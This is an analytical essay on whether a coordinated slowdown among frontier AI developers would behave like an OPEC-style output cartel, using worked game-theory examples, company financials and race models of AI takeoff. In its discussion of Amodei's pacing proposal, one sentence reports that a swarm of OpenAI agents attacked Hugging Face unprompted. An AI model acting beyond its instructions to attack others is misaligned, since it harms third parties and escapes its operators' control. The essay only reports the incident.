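# How Restraint on AI Capability Differs from a Commodity Output Cartel, and What That Does to Its Stability

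## The comparison with cartels, and when a cartel holds together

An output cartel is an agreement among rival producers to sell less than they would in competition, so that the price rises. The standard example is OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, whose member states agree on a limit, or quota, for how much oil each pumps. In 2026, people arguing about artificial intelligence made the comparison with cartels. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI systems at or near the highest existing level of capability, were debating in public whether to slow down together. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In that debate, restraint means deliberately slowing or stopping any work that would make AI systems more capable.

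Some people use the comparison to predict that any agreement among AI companies will fall apart, because the companies will cheat as oil producers do when they pump more than they promised. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, a column for the news site Semafor, makes a similar prediction based on the character of the people involved. He argues that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants no part of such a cartel and that cutthroat competition seems ingrained in technology executives. The economic case for expecting collapse doesn't depend on temperament, since mild and patient executives would face the same temptation to cheat.

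Others use the comparison as an accusation. They argue that a slowdown agreed among rivals is itself a cartel, whatever its members say about safety. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that US courts could treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output. The forecast and the accusation are in tension, since an agreement too weak to last can do customers little harm. Both also rest on the assumption that AI capability behaves enough like oil for the lessons of oil cartels to apply.

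### What the developers have proposed, and what they have agreed

The idea of a joint slowdown is older than the cartel comparison. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett proposed, in *Coordinated pausing*, that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone develop a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, and the other developers would be told and would stop work on similar models. Developers would also stop releasing such models, restrict access to similar ones already on the market and hold back related research papers. They would then study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place, and would resume work only when the models met agreed safety thresholds.

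Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, in which developers comply because of public pressure alone, an agreement among themselves, a single auditor who tests the models of several companies that have agreed to pause if any one model fails, or a law. They write that without a law, nothing enforces the scheme by default and it would rely on developers' goodwill, though whistleblower programs or an outside investigator could help. They leave open where the danger threshold should lie and which models count as "similar". An oil quota applies all the time, but this scheme requires a pause only after a model fails a test, so most of the time there might be no restraint to cheat on except the duty to run the tests honestly.

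By 2026 the heads of the companies were discussing restraint themselves. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that someone at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and that he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement very hard to get. In June Anthropic floated "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing. According to Scientific American, the company's two conditions were that the leading labs take part and that there be a credible way to show they had slowed. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic meant it.

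The proposal that set off the talk of cartels came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for "pacing". The word means restraint that lets capability advance no faster than safety work does, and Amodei separates it from a pause, which stops capability work for a time. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. His plan has three steps:

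- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, the access an employee would have, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares this with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the step on its own.
- *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that some useful forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
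- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Only coordination on the rate of progress resembles a cartel. Embedded evaluators don't restrict capability, and Holland & Knight points out that a company can admit them without dealing with its competitors. According to the firm, companies that coordinate on the rate of progress might limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. They could also set checkpoints, so that a model that can break into software above some success rate must pass agreed safety certifications before its developer develops it further.

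Two rival developers replied quickly and briefly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither statement endorses the whole plan. According to NPR's *Key leaders sound the alarm on AI* (2026), Hassabis also agreed, while President Trump objected that the United States must keep its lead over China, though he did not rule out "guardrails". Four of the best-known developers now favoured pacing as an idea, with Zuckerberg outside the group. Two of the four had promised to admit evaluators, but nobody had promised a rival that they would slow down.

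Little had changed on that last point by early December. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call the commitments voluntary. The signatories met officials again on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but no limit on speed. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Folha de Pernambuco, *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*, 2026).

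In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) now asks for a law that would include speed limits, though he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the central figure is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own, "as an experiment". The mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate in a blog post, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A limit that one company sets for itself and can lift when it likes is not an agreement. As of early December 2026 no frontier developer had publicly accepted a binding limit on the speed of its capability work in an agreement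 with a rival, so the argument over cartels concerns a proposal that nobody has yet tried.

### How an output cartel works

The history of oil shows that producers gain by limiting output together, and that each can gain by not limiting its own. After prospectors struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859, production soared and the price fell from $20 a barrel to as little as 10 cents within two years. Texas later imposed production limits, enforced by armed troops on horseback, and kept quotas until 1972. OPEC then took over managing the market. DT Next's *Slippery oil*, which tells this history, adds that prices collapsed when OPEC decided against cutting production in 2014. Over the past decade OPEC and a group of other producers led by Russia (together OPEC+) have held output down, and outside the pandemic Brent crude has mostly stayed between $65 and $80.

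The same high price also tempts members to produce more. A producer with spare wells can sell an extra barrel at the price that everyone else's restraint has created, while the other producers bear most of the loss from the resulting fall in price. In a recent case, the United Arab Emirates left OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 after spending heavily on new capacity that its quota kept idle. Semafor's *OPEC+’s is managing sentiment, not oil supply* (2026) puts its output before the Iran war at about 3.4 million barrels a day and its planned capacity at 5 million by 2027. DT Next cautions that politics also mattered, because senior Emiratis resented how little support Saudi Arabia had given them under Iranian attack. Semafor also reports that the group was already struggling to hold Iraq and Kazakhstan to their commitments, and that Saudi Arabia must again choose between defending the price with its own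 cuts and keeping its market share.

The forecasters are right that oil producers cheat, but the UAE stayed in OPEC for nearly sixty years before leaving. A cartel can still move the price even if its members cheat for decades, so predicting that members will cheat is different from predicting that the agreement will collapse.

### Three firms and a quota

The temptation to cheat can be calculated in a simple example. Three identical firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price equals 100 minus the total quantity they sell.

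If the three firms act as one, their total income peaks at 2,500, when they sell 50 units at a price of 50. Split equally, that gives each firm a quota of 16.7 units and a profit of 833. If instead each firm picks its own best quantity, taking the other two as given (Cournot competition), each sells 25 units. The total is then 75, the price falls to 25, and each firm earns 625. The cartel therefore raises each firm's profit by 208 per period.

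If one firm sells one unit more than its quota, the price drops from 50 to 49. The firm gains about 32, because it earns 49 on the extra unit and loses 1 on each of the 16.7 units it was already selling. Its two rivals lose about 33 between them. Cartels are hard to run because extra output benefits the firm that sells it but leaves the group as a whole worse off.

The table shows what one firm earns by keeping to its quota and by selling the competitive quantity, for each thing its rivals might do.

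| The two rivals | The firm sells 16.7 | The firm sells 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell 16.7 | 833 | 1,042 |
| One sells 16.7, the other 25 | 694 | 833 |
| Both sell 25 | 556 | 625 |

The right-hand figure is higher in every row, so a firm earns more by breaking the quota whatever the others do. But each firm earns less when all three break it (625) than when all three keep it (833), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

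Journalists have described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, written in July when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace, says that AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. GZERO Media's *AI leaders call for development slowdown* adds that if everyone else slows, a company that does not "stands to reap huge rewards". The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if this second claim is also true, because a firm that fears slowing alone may still prefer to slow when the others do. The executives' own remarks don't show which case applies. Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause that everyone joined, but the three firms above would also vote for the quota, and each would then be tempted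 to exceed it.

### The stability threshold

The quota would fail if the three firms competed only once. But they compete every period, so a firm that cheats in one period faces rivals who know about it in the next. Whether this deters cheating depends on three amounts.

The *cooperative payoff* is what a firm earns per period while everyone keeps the agreement, here 833. The *cheating payoff* is what a firm earns in the period when it alone breaks the agreement and nobody has noticed. If its two rivals each sell 16.7 units, its most profitable quantity is 33.3 units. The price then falls to 33.3, and the cheating firm earns 1,111. The two honest firms earn 556 each, less than the 625 they would earn under open competition. The *punishment payoff* is what a firm earns per period after the agreement has broken down. In the simplest version, the other firms respond to cheating by returning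 to competition permanently, so the punishment payoff is 625. This threat is believable because selling 25 units is each firm's best choice when it expects the others to do the same.

The fourth number is the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of earnings next period. It lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a firm values 100 next period as much as 90 now. A firm has a lower discount factor if it doubts whether the business will still exist next period or urgently needs cash.

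A firm that cheats gains 1,111 − 833 = 278 once. From the next period on it loses 833 − 625 = 208 in every period. If *d* is the discount factor, a payment of 1 in every period from the next one onward is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today. Keeping the agreement therefore pays when

208 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 278,

which holds when *d* is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. At exactly that value the stream of losses is worth 208 × 4/3, or 278, and the firm is indifferent.

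The same steps with any three payoffs give the general rule:

**stability threshold = (cheating payoff − cooperative payoff) / (cheating payoff − punishment payoff)**

The threshold is the lowest discount factor at which keeping the agreement pays better than breaking it, so a lower threshold means a more stable agreement. The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is the drop in the cheat's payoff from the period of cheating to each period after the agreement breaks down. In the example, the gain is 1,111 − 833 = 278 and the drop is 1,111 − 625 = 486, so the threshold is 278/486, or about 0.57.

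The threshold is zero if cheating pays no more than cooperating, and the agreement then needs no policing. The threshold rises if cheating becomes more profitable, the gain from cooperation shrinks, or the punishment becomes milder. It reaches 1 if firms would earn as much after a breakdown as under the agreement, and then no firm is patient enough to cooperate. The threshold also rises with the number of firms. With the same demand, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.53, while ten need at least 0.75, because each of the ten has a smaller share to protect and more of the market to take.

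A threshold of 0.57 is low. It corresponds to an interest rate of 75% per period, and if a period is a year, few solvent companies discount the future that heavily, so the cartel should hold easily. Real cartels hold together less easily, partly because they face problems that the example leaves out. Its firms are identical, whereas much of OPEC's quarrelling is about how much its members differ. At the end of November 2026, the group again put off reassessing how much each member can produce. *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather* (Johnston, 2026) links the reassessment to renewed threats that Iraq might quit unless it got an unreasonably high estimate. Iraq's oil ministry denied on 30 November that it was considering suspending its membership, according to *OPEC+ Holds Targets; Iraq Denies Leaving OPEC* (2026) on Semblen, a site that compares news coverage. The example also assumes that rivals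 discover cheating after one period. A period is really the time they take to notice and respond, and the longer it is, the lower the discount factor.

I would not read much into 0.57 itself, then.

The number is more useful as a baseline for judging whether a change in any one payoff makes an agreement easier or harder to keep.

Six parts of the mechanism change when the producers hold back AI capability instead of oil.

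| Part | Oil cartel | Restraint on AI capability | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from restraint | A higher price on fewer barrels | Time for safety work, with no automatic rise in price | Cooperative payoff |
| Division of the reward | Quotas split the income | Most of the reward may go to whoever is ahead | Cooperative and cheating payoffs |
| Motive | Money | Money, and fear of a disaster that would also hit the cheat | Cheating payoff |
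| Measurement | Barrels | No agreed unit, and much of the work happens inside the company | Time before rivals notice |
| Punishment | Rivals pump more and the price falls | Rivals resume work, but the cheat keeps what it has learned | Punishment payoff |
| Legal position | The members are governments | The members are companies subject to antitrust law, which governments could waive or replace with rules of their own | Whether the parties can make an agreement, and who enforces it |

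## What the participants gain from holding back

An output cartel raises its members' profits as soon as it works, and the extra money comes from buyers. In the three-firm example, buyers pay 2,500 for 50 units under the quota, compared with 1,875 for 75 units under competition. The difference of 625, split three ways, gives each firm about 208 more.

Unlike a member of an output cartel, a developer that stops training a stronger AI model can sell as much of its existing models as before. Supply might even rise, because chips no longer used for training can answer customers' requests. Buyers get the better model later, say in the autumn instead of the spring, and meanwhile pay the old price for the old one. They lose the improvement during the delay, but that loss doesn't become revenue for anyone.

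In the example, the three firms would still sell 75 units at a price of 25, and each would still earn 625. The cooperative payoff then equals the punishment payoff, so the stability threshold is 1 and the agreement can't hold.

With the cheating payoff fixed at 1,111, the rule from the previous section simplifies to

**stability threshold = 1 − (gain from the agreement per period) / 486**

where the gain is the cooperative payoff minus 625. The quota's gain of 208 gives 0.57. A gain of 100, which makes the cooperative payoff 725, gives 0.79. Firms that discount the future at more than about 26% per period would break that agreement, whereas the quota survives discounting of up to 75%.

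So the gain has to come from something other than a higher price. Supporters of a slowdown mostly cite a lower risk of disaster. Critics suspect that participants would also profit financially, and if the critics are right, an agreement would be more stable than the supporters' reasons alone would make it.

### Agreements not to improve a product

Rival firms can profit from a joint decision not to improve, even if nobody raises a price. Research costs money, and some of it only moves customers from one firm to another. Suppose each of the three firms spends 100 a period on improvements that merely win customers from the other two, and the 625 is what it keeps after paying for them. If all three stop, each keeps its customers and saves 100, and the cooperative payoff is 725. But some improvements also bring in new customers, or make existing ones willing to pay more, and a firm that stops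 making them gives up that income. So

**cooperative payoff = 625 + research cost saved − income lost**

A firm that saves 208 and loses no income earns 833, the same as under the oil quota, and the threshold is again 0.57. If it saves 208 and loses 108, it earns 725. If it loses more than it saves, it earns less than 625 and has no commercial reason to sign.

Carmakers have made agreements of this kind. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million under EU competition law over an arrangement with Daimler. Diesel cars can clean nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 the three groups agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean better than the law required and had avoided competing to do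 so. Daimler, which revealed the arrangement, was not fined.

The Commission calculates fines from sales, not from the profit an agreement brought, so the participants' gain has to be inferred. A smaller tank costs less, weighs less and leaves room for other equipment. No company had to worry that a rival would advertise a cleaner car and force it to match.

In an older American case, the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four big American carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, in January 1969. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing devices against smog, and to introduce them only on a common date. The companies settled the same year without admitting guilt. If the allegation was right, each of them put off the cost of a device that few buyers would have paid extra for. California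 law also gave them a reason to wait for each other, because smog devices became compulsory on new cars once the state had approved two of them. A carmaker that developed one could therefore have helped make them compulsory for itself and its competitors. In 1964 the state approved four devices from companies outside the car industry, and the carmakers then fitted their own a year earlier than they had said was possible.

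These cases show that an agreement not to improve can last for years without rewarding its members with higher prices, but they are a poor guide to how much AI developers would gain. Cleaner exhaust benefits everyone who breathes the air, and the car's buyer gets very little of that benefit, so the carmakers saved money and lost almost no income. Buyers of AI do pay for improvement. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

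### The money AI developers could save

*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that the race forces developers to spend so much on training and expansion that they lose money. Pacing, it says, would let the current leaders trim this spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. If so, the formula's term for research cost saved would be large.

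The accounts support this argument better for OpenAI than for Anthropic. The Anthropic figures in the table come from its share-sale prospectus, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and from later disclosures. Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) gives OpenAI's 2025 figures, and Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gives third-quarter figures for both companies.

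| Developer and period | Revenue ($bn) | Operating result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.29 | −0.69 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17 | −0.57 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13 | about −21 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10 | −10.9 |

OpenAI's quarterly loss is derived from its adjusted margin of −109%, while its 2025 loss is spending minus revenue, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The difference between the companies is too large for that to matter. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, and Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that it is on track to use up another $40 billion in 2027. Its revenue is also uncertain. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised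 revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

Anthropic, which proposed pacing, was close to breaking even. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 is an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares. The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

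Anthropic could still save a lot in theory by holding back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. By its estimate, at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, and $2.38 billion went on serving customers. If Anthropic had halved the $5.93 billion without losing revenue, its operating loss of $0.69 billion would have become a profit of about $2.3 billion.

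Anthropic could not have done so quickly, because it has already promised to pay for most of its chips. Tom's Hardware adds up about $800 billion of contracts running as far as 2036, and Anthropic can leave most of them only if the supplier defaults or fails to deliver. The main exception is a deal with Musk's SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. TechCentral.ie counts at least $417 billion as firm commitments, equal to nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026. A cartel member gets the higher price at once, but a developer bound by such contracts would wait years for much of its saving. For a firm with a discount factor of 0.8, a gain of 208 a period is worth 1,040 if it starts now and about 530 if it starts three periods later.

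Amodei's proposal would save developers less than a full pause would, because they could spend the 60 to 90 days of waiting on safety work, which also needs chips.

A more promising use of idle training chips is serving customers. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that demand exceeds its computing power. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on computing power to serve customers. Additional capacity would earn less than that, since the company would have to find buyers and pay its resellers their cut, but it could still earn more than it cost. Unlike members of a commodity cartel, the participants would then be selling more.

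### The income they could lose

Participants must weigh these savings against the income that new models bring in. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest supply contracts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, while the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 ran at about $46 billion a year. Anthropic must more than double its sales to pay for them. If that growth depends on better models, a slowdown would make the contracts harder to pay for.

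Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company earns its money from being ahead of its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On his reading, it will slow down only if the whole industry does. TechCentral.ie quotes a warning from the same document that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without them. These passages don't refute the accusation that joint restraint is a cartel, because a company that describes slowing down alone as a business risk may still profit from slowing down together with its rivals.

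How much income developers would lose in a joint slowdown depends on where the revenue from new models comes from. If it comes from rivals' customers, the developers as a group lose nothing by stopping. If it comes from new customers, or from existing ones who can now do more, they all lose that income. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% and OpenAI's by roughly 50%, which suggests the second explanation, since neither company could have grown that fast by taking customers from the other. But some of this growth would have happened without new models, as businesses learned to use the ones they had. The published figures don't show how much, and it would probably take an actual pause to find out.

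The developers would also gain unequally, which matters for stability because the agreement needs all its members. Suppose one of the three firms gains 208 a period from holding back and another gains 50. The first needs a discount factor of at least 0.57 to stay in, and the second needs at least 0.90. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends on the firm with the least to gain, and a large saving for OpenAI would not keep Anthropic in.

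### Prices, ageing models and smaller rivals

Critics also expect a slowdown to protect what the developers already own. The Slovenian magazine Moški svet argues that if the law slowed development, expensive hardware would keep its value longer. It adds that the price war would stop, because cheaper competitors could not release comparable models.

AI prices have been falling fast. Morningstar, an investment research company cited by TechCentral.ie, found that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20% in September. Firms in such a market would gain from a slowdown even if it only made prices fall more slowly.

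It isn't clear that a slowdown among the leaders would have that effect. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training the best model is very expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. Each increase in capability takes a disproportionate increase in computing power, so a developer that aims slightly below the frontier saves most of the cost. Better algorithms also keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level. Makers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, therefore follow close behind the leaders and often give their models away. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months, according to TechCentral.ie.

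This weakens the argument that models would keep their value. Suppose a model costs 6 to train and earns 2 a month after the cost of serving it. Replacing it after twelve months instead of six would raise its profit from 6 to 18, but only if it still earned 2 a month in the second half-year. If the leaders stood still for a year, open models would catch up well before the year ended, and the leaders would then be selling something customers could get almost for free. Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, sent more than half of the text it handled in August to open models. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, which suggests how much the lead is worth.

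The argument about chips has a similar flaw. A chip loses value when a better one arrives, and Nvidia and the other chipmakers would keep releasing better ones. If developers wanted fewer chips for training, the old ones might lose value sooner.

A slowdown would therefore protect prices only if it also bound the followers, which in practice means a law. Critics say the developers want such a law. The American Conservative compares pacing with a plan promoted during the Great Depression by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric. Swope wanted trade associations to keep prices high, and his plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. It became much of the basis for the National Recovery Administration, the New Deal agency that oversaw industry codes. Moški svet reports that American airlines lobbied in 1938, in the name of safety, for a strict regulator that then kept cheaper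 competitors out for forty years.

Those schemes controlled prices or decided who could enter the market. A limit on capability does neither directly. Under a rule that covers only companies at the frontier, a smaller firm could keep improving until it reached the frontier, and would then have to slow down too. The leaders would be safe from being overtaken, but they would still face imitators, who drive prices down. The critics' case is much stronger against rules with high fixed costs, such as compulsory audits that a small company can't afford, or against bans on releasing open models. It is strongest against an international agreement that also restrained the Chinese makers of cheap open models. A voluntary agreement among the leading American developers would benefit them far less commercially, and might well leave them worse off, because their lead over everyone outside the agreement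 would shrink. If each firm in the example ended up with 600 a period instead of 625, the threshold would be 1.05, which is higher than any discount factor can be.

### What the missing price rise removes

The high price that rewards a cartel's members also helps break up the cartel. In the example, the entire difference of 486 between the cheating payoff and the punishment payoff comes from the cheat's two rivals still keeping to their quotas.

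Outsiders also profit from the cartel's restraint. If a fourth firm enters while the cartel keeps its total at 50 units, the newcomer earns the most by selling 25. The price falls to 25, the newcomer earns 625, and each cartel member's profit drops from 833 to 417. If the newcomer instead enters the competitive market, where the three firms already sell 75 units, it can earn only about 156. An outsider that had to spend 500 a period to set up would therefore enter the cartel's market but not the competitive one. When crude oil sold for around $100 a barrel in the years before 2014, American companies found it worthwhile to drill for shale oil, and their output helped bring the price down.

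A commodity cartel raises the price, which attracts newcomers and rewards members who sell more than they agreed to. If an agreement to hold back AI capability doesn't raise the price of AI service, it doesn't make the market more attractive to newcomers, although it may give existing followers time to catch up. A member that cheats on such an agreement gains a better model than its rivals have.

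The reward for cheating could be smaller than an oil producer's. Suppose that holding back brings each firm 725 a period, and that a firm which secretly goes on improving its product earns 825 before the others notice. The threshold is then (825 − 725)/(825 − 625) = 0.50, so the agreement is more stable than the oil quota, although its members gain less than half as much from it. If holding back brings no gain, the cooperative payoff is 625 and the threshold is 1 for any cheating payoff above that, so a weaker temptation doesn't help. Where there is some gain, the size of the cheating payoff matters a great deal. With a cooperative payoff of 725, holding back is more stable than the quota if the capability lead from cheating is worth less than about 858, and less stable if it is worth more.

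## One large prize instead of agreed market shares

In the last example, a firm that secretly improved its product earned more until its rivals noticed, and then lost the advantage. But an AI developer that pulls ahead may keep some of its lead after the others resume development. Some people even think the first developer to reach a sufficiently capable system will take most of the market for good, which economists call a winner-take-all prize.

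An output cartel's gain arrives every period as income from sales rather than as one large prize, and the members can divide that income in any proportions. If Iraq thinks its oil quota is too small, the other members can raise it by 100,000 barrels a day, cut another member's quota by the same amount, and change the figures again next year. Members quarrel about the division, often bitterly, but there is always some number between any two demands.

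Developers can't divide first place among themselves. Three of them could agree that the winner will pay the other two, but the payment would fall due when the winner no longer needed anything from them. An OPEC member that cuts output this month can see whether the others cut theirs, and pump more next month if they didn't. A developer that gives up its chance of leading would be trusting a promise it can't enforce on its own once the race is over.

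### A lasting prize in the three-firm example

Suppose the three firms have a discount factor of 0.9, so that 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 10. A firm that keeps the quota earns 833 in every period, which is worth 8,333. A firm that breaks it earns 1,111 now and 625 in every later period, which is worth 6,736, or 1,597 less.

Now add a prize. On top of their ordinary earnings, one of the three will eventually win something lasting. If all keep the agreement, each has a one-in-three chance of it. A firm that cheats gets a head start and a better chance, so cheating pays when

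**(cheat's chance of winning − 1/3) × value of the prize > 1,597**

That is only 1.9 periods of cartel profit. A permanent monopoly of the whole market would be worth 2,500 × 10, or 25,000. If cheating guaranteed that a firm would win, a prize of about 2,400 would be enough to break the agreement.

Patience also does less to protect the agreement, because a patient firm gives more weight both to the cartel profits it would lose by cheating and to a prize that pays out over many periods. If a cheating firm expects its lead to bring in an extra 100 a period after the agreement breaks down, its punishment payoff is 725 instead of 625, and the stability threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.72. At an extra 208, it earns as much after the breakdown as before it, and the threshold is 1.

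The prospect of a new product can weaken a price cartel even if nobody cheats to get it. If there is some chance in each period that an innovation will sweep the old market away, future cartel profits count for less, as they would if the firms were less patient. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three firms can keep their quota only while that chance stays below about 37% a period. Smyth's *An Experiment on Innovation and Collusion* found significantly higher average prices in laboratory markets with little innovation than in otherwise identical markets with a lot of it. Smyth attributes the difference to the participants' greater common experience of the low-innovation markets, so the experiment doesn't directly test this calculation.

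### Gan's model of the contest

The idea that a prize for arriving first makes developers careless goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain ground by skimping on safety. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are three teams, none knows its own ability or anyone else's, and ability can vary as much as caution can, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 and 33% at 0.5.

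*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the contest in months and money. Three labs go through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A lab that chooses a larger share finishes sooner but usually runs a greater risk of disaster, because safety research has had less time to make the later models less dangerous. A disaster at any lab wipes out all three.

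If there is no disaster, each lab ends up with a business of a certain value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. Half of the industry's final value therefore goes to the winner, and the labs hold the other half in equal parts. The chance of winning depends on when each lab arrives:

**chance of lab 1 = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))**

Here T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the three labs' arrival dates in months, and κ (kappa) is the contest sensitivity, which sets how much a head start matters. If κ is 0, each lab has an equal chance of winning the prize. If κ is very large, the first lab to arrive always wins. Gan's value for κ is 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time, so the contest is far from winner-take-all.

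With these odds, the three-firm example shows how large a prize must be before a given head start makes cheating worthwhile.

| Cheat's head start | Its chance of winning | Prize above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 36% | about 58,000 |
| 4 months | 40% | about 22,900 |
| 12 months | 55% | about 7,300 |
| Enough to be certain | 100% | about 2,400 |

The whole market is worth 25,000, so even if the winner took all of it, a seven-week lead would not be enough to tempt a firm, while a four-month lead would be just enough.

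The next step in the model is to calculate how much a month is worth to a lab. When the three labs are level, arriving one month earlier raises a lab's chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 2.5% of everything the lab expects to own at the end. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25% at Gan's discount rate. So a racing lab gives up 2.75% of its stake when it accepts a month's delay.

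In return it gets a lower risk of disaster, but slowing down makes only its own models safer, and they cause a third of the industry's hazard. A month's delay is worth 2.75% to the lab only if the same delay at all three labs would cut the total hazard by three times as much, or 8.3%. Gan calls this figure the lab's hurdle:

**racing hurdle = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%**

The first term comes from impatience and from the hazard that each lab ignores. The second comes from the contest, where 2 is the number of rivals and 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Under a common rule, the three labs arrive together and no lab's odds of winning change. The only drawback of waiting another month is being paid later, so the hurdle falls to 0.25%.

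| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster | Hurdle for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| Racing, but the prize ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 0.75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 0.25% |

A common rule lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest, and with it the reward for speed, lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But this share depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after the other cause, which is that labs ignore part of the hazard their own research adds. If the labs first start counting all of that hazard, the risk drops from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply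 each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard needs three times as large a safety gain to offset the same advantage in the contest.

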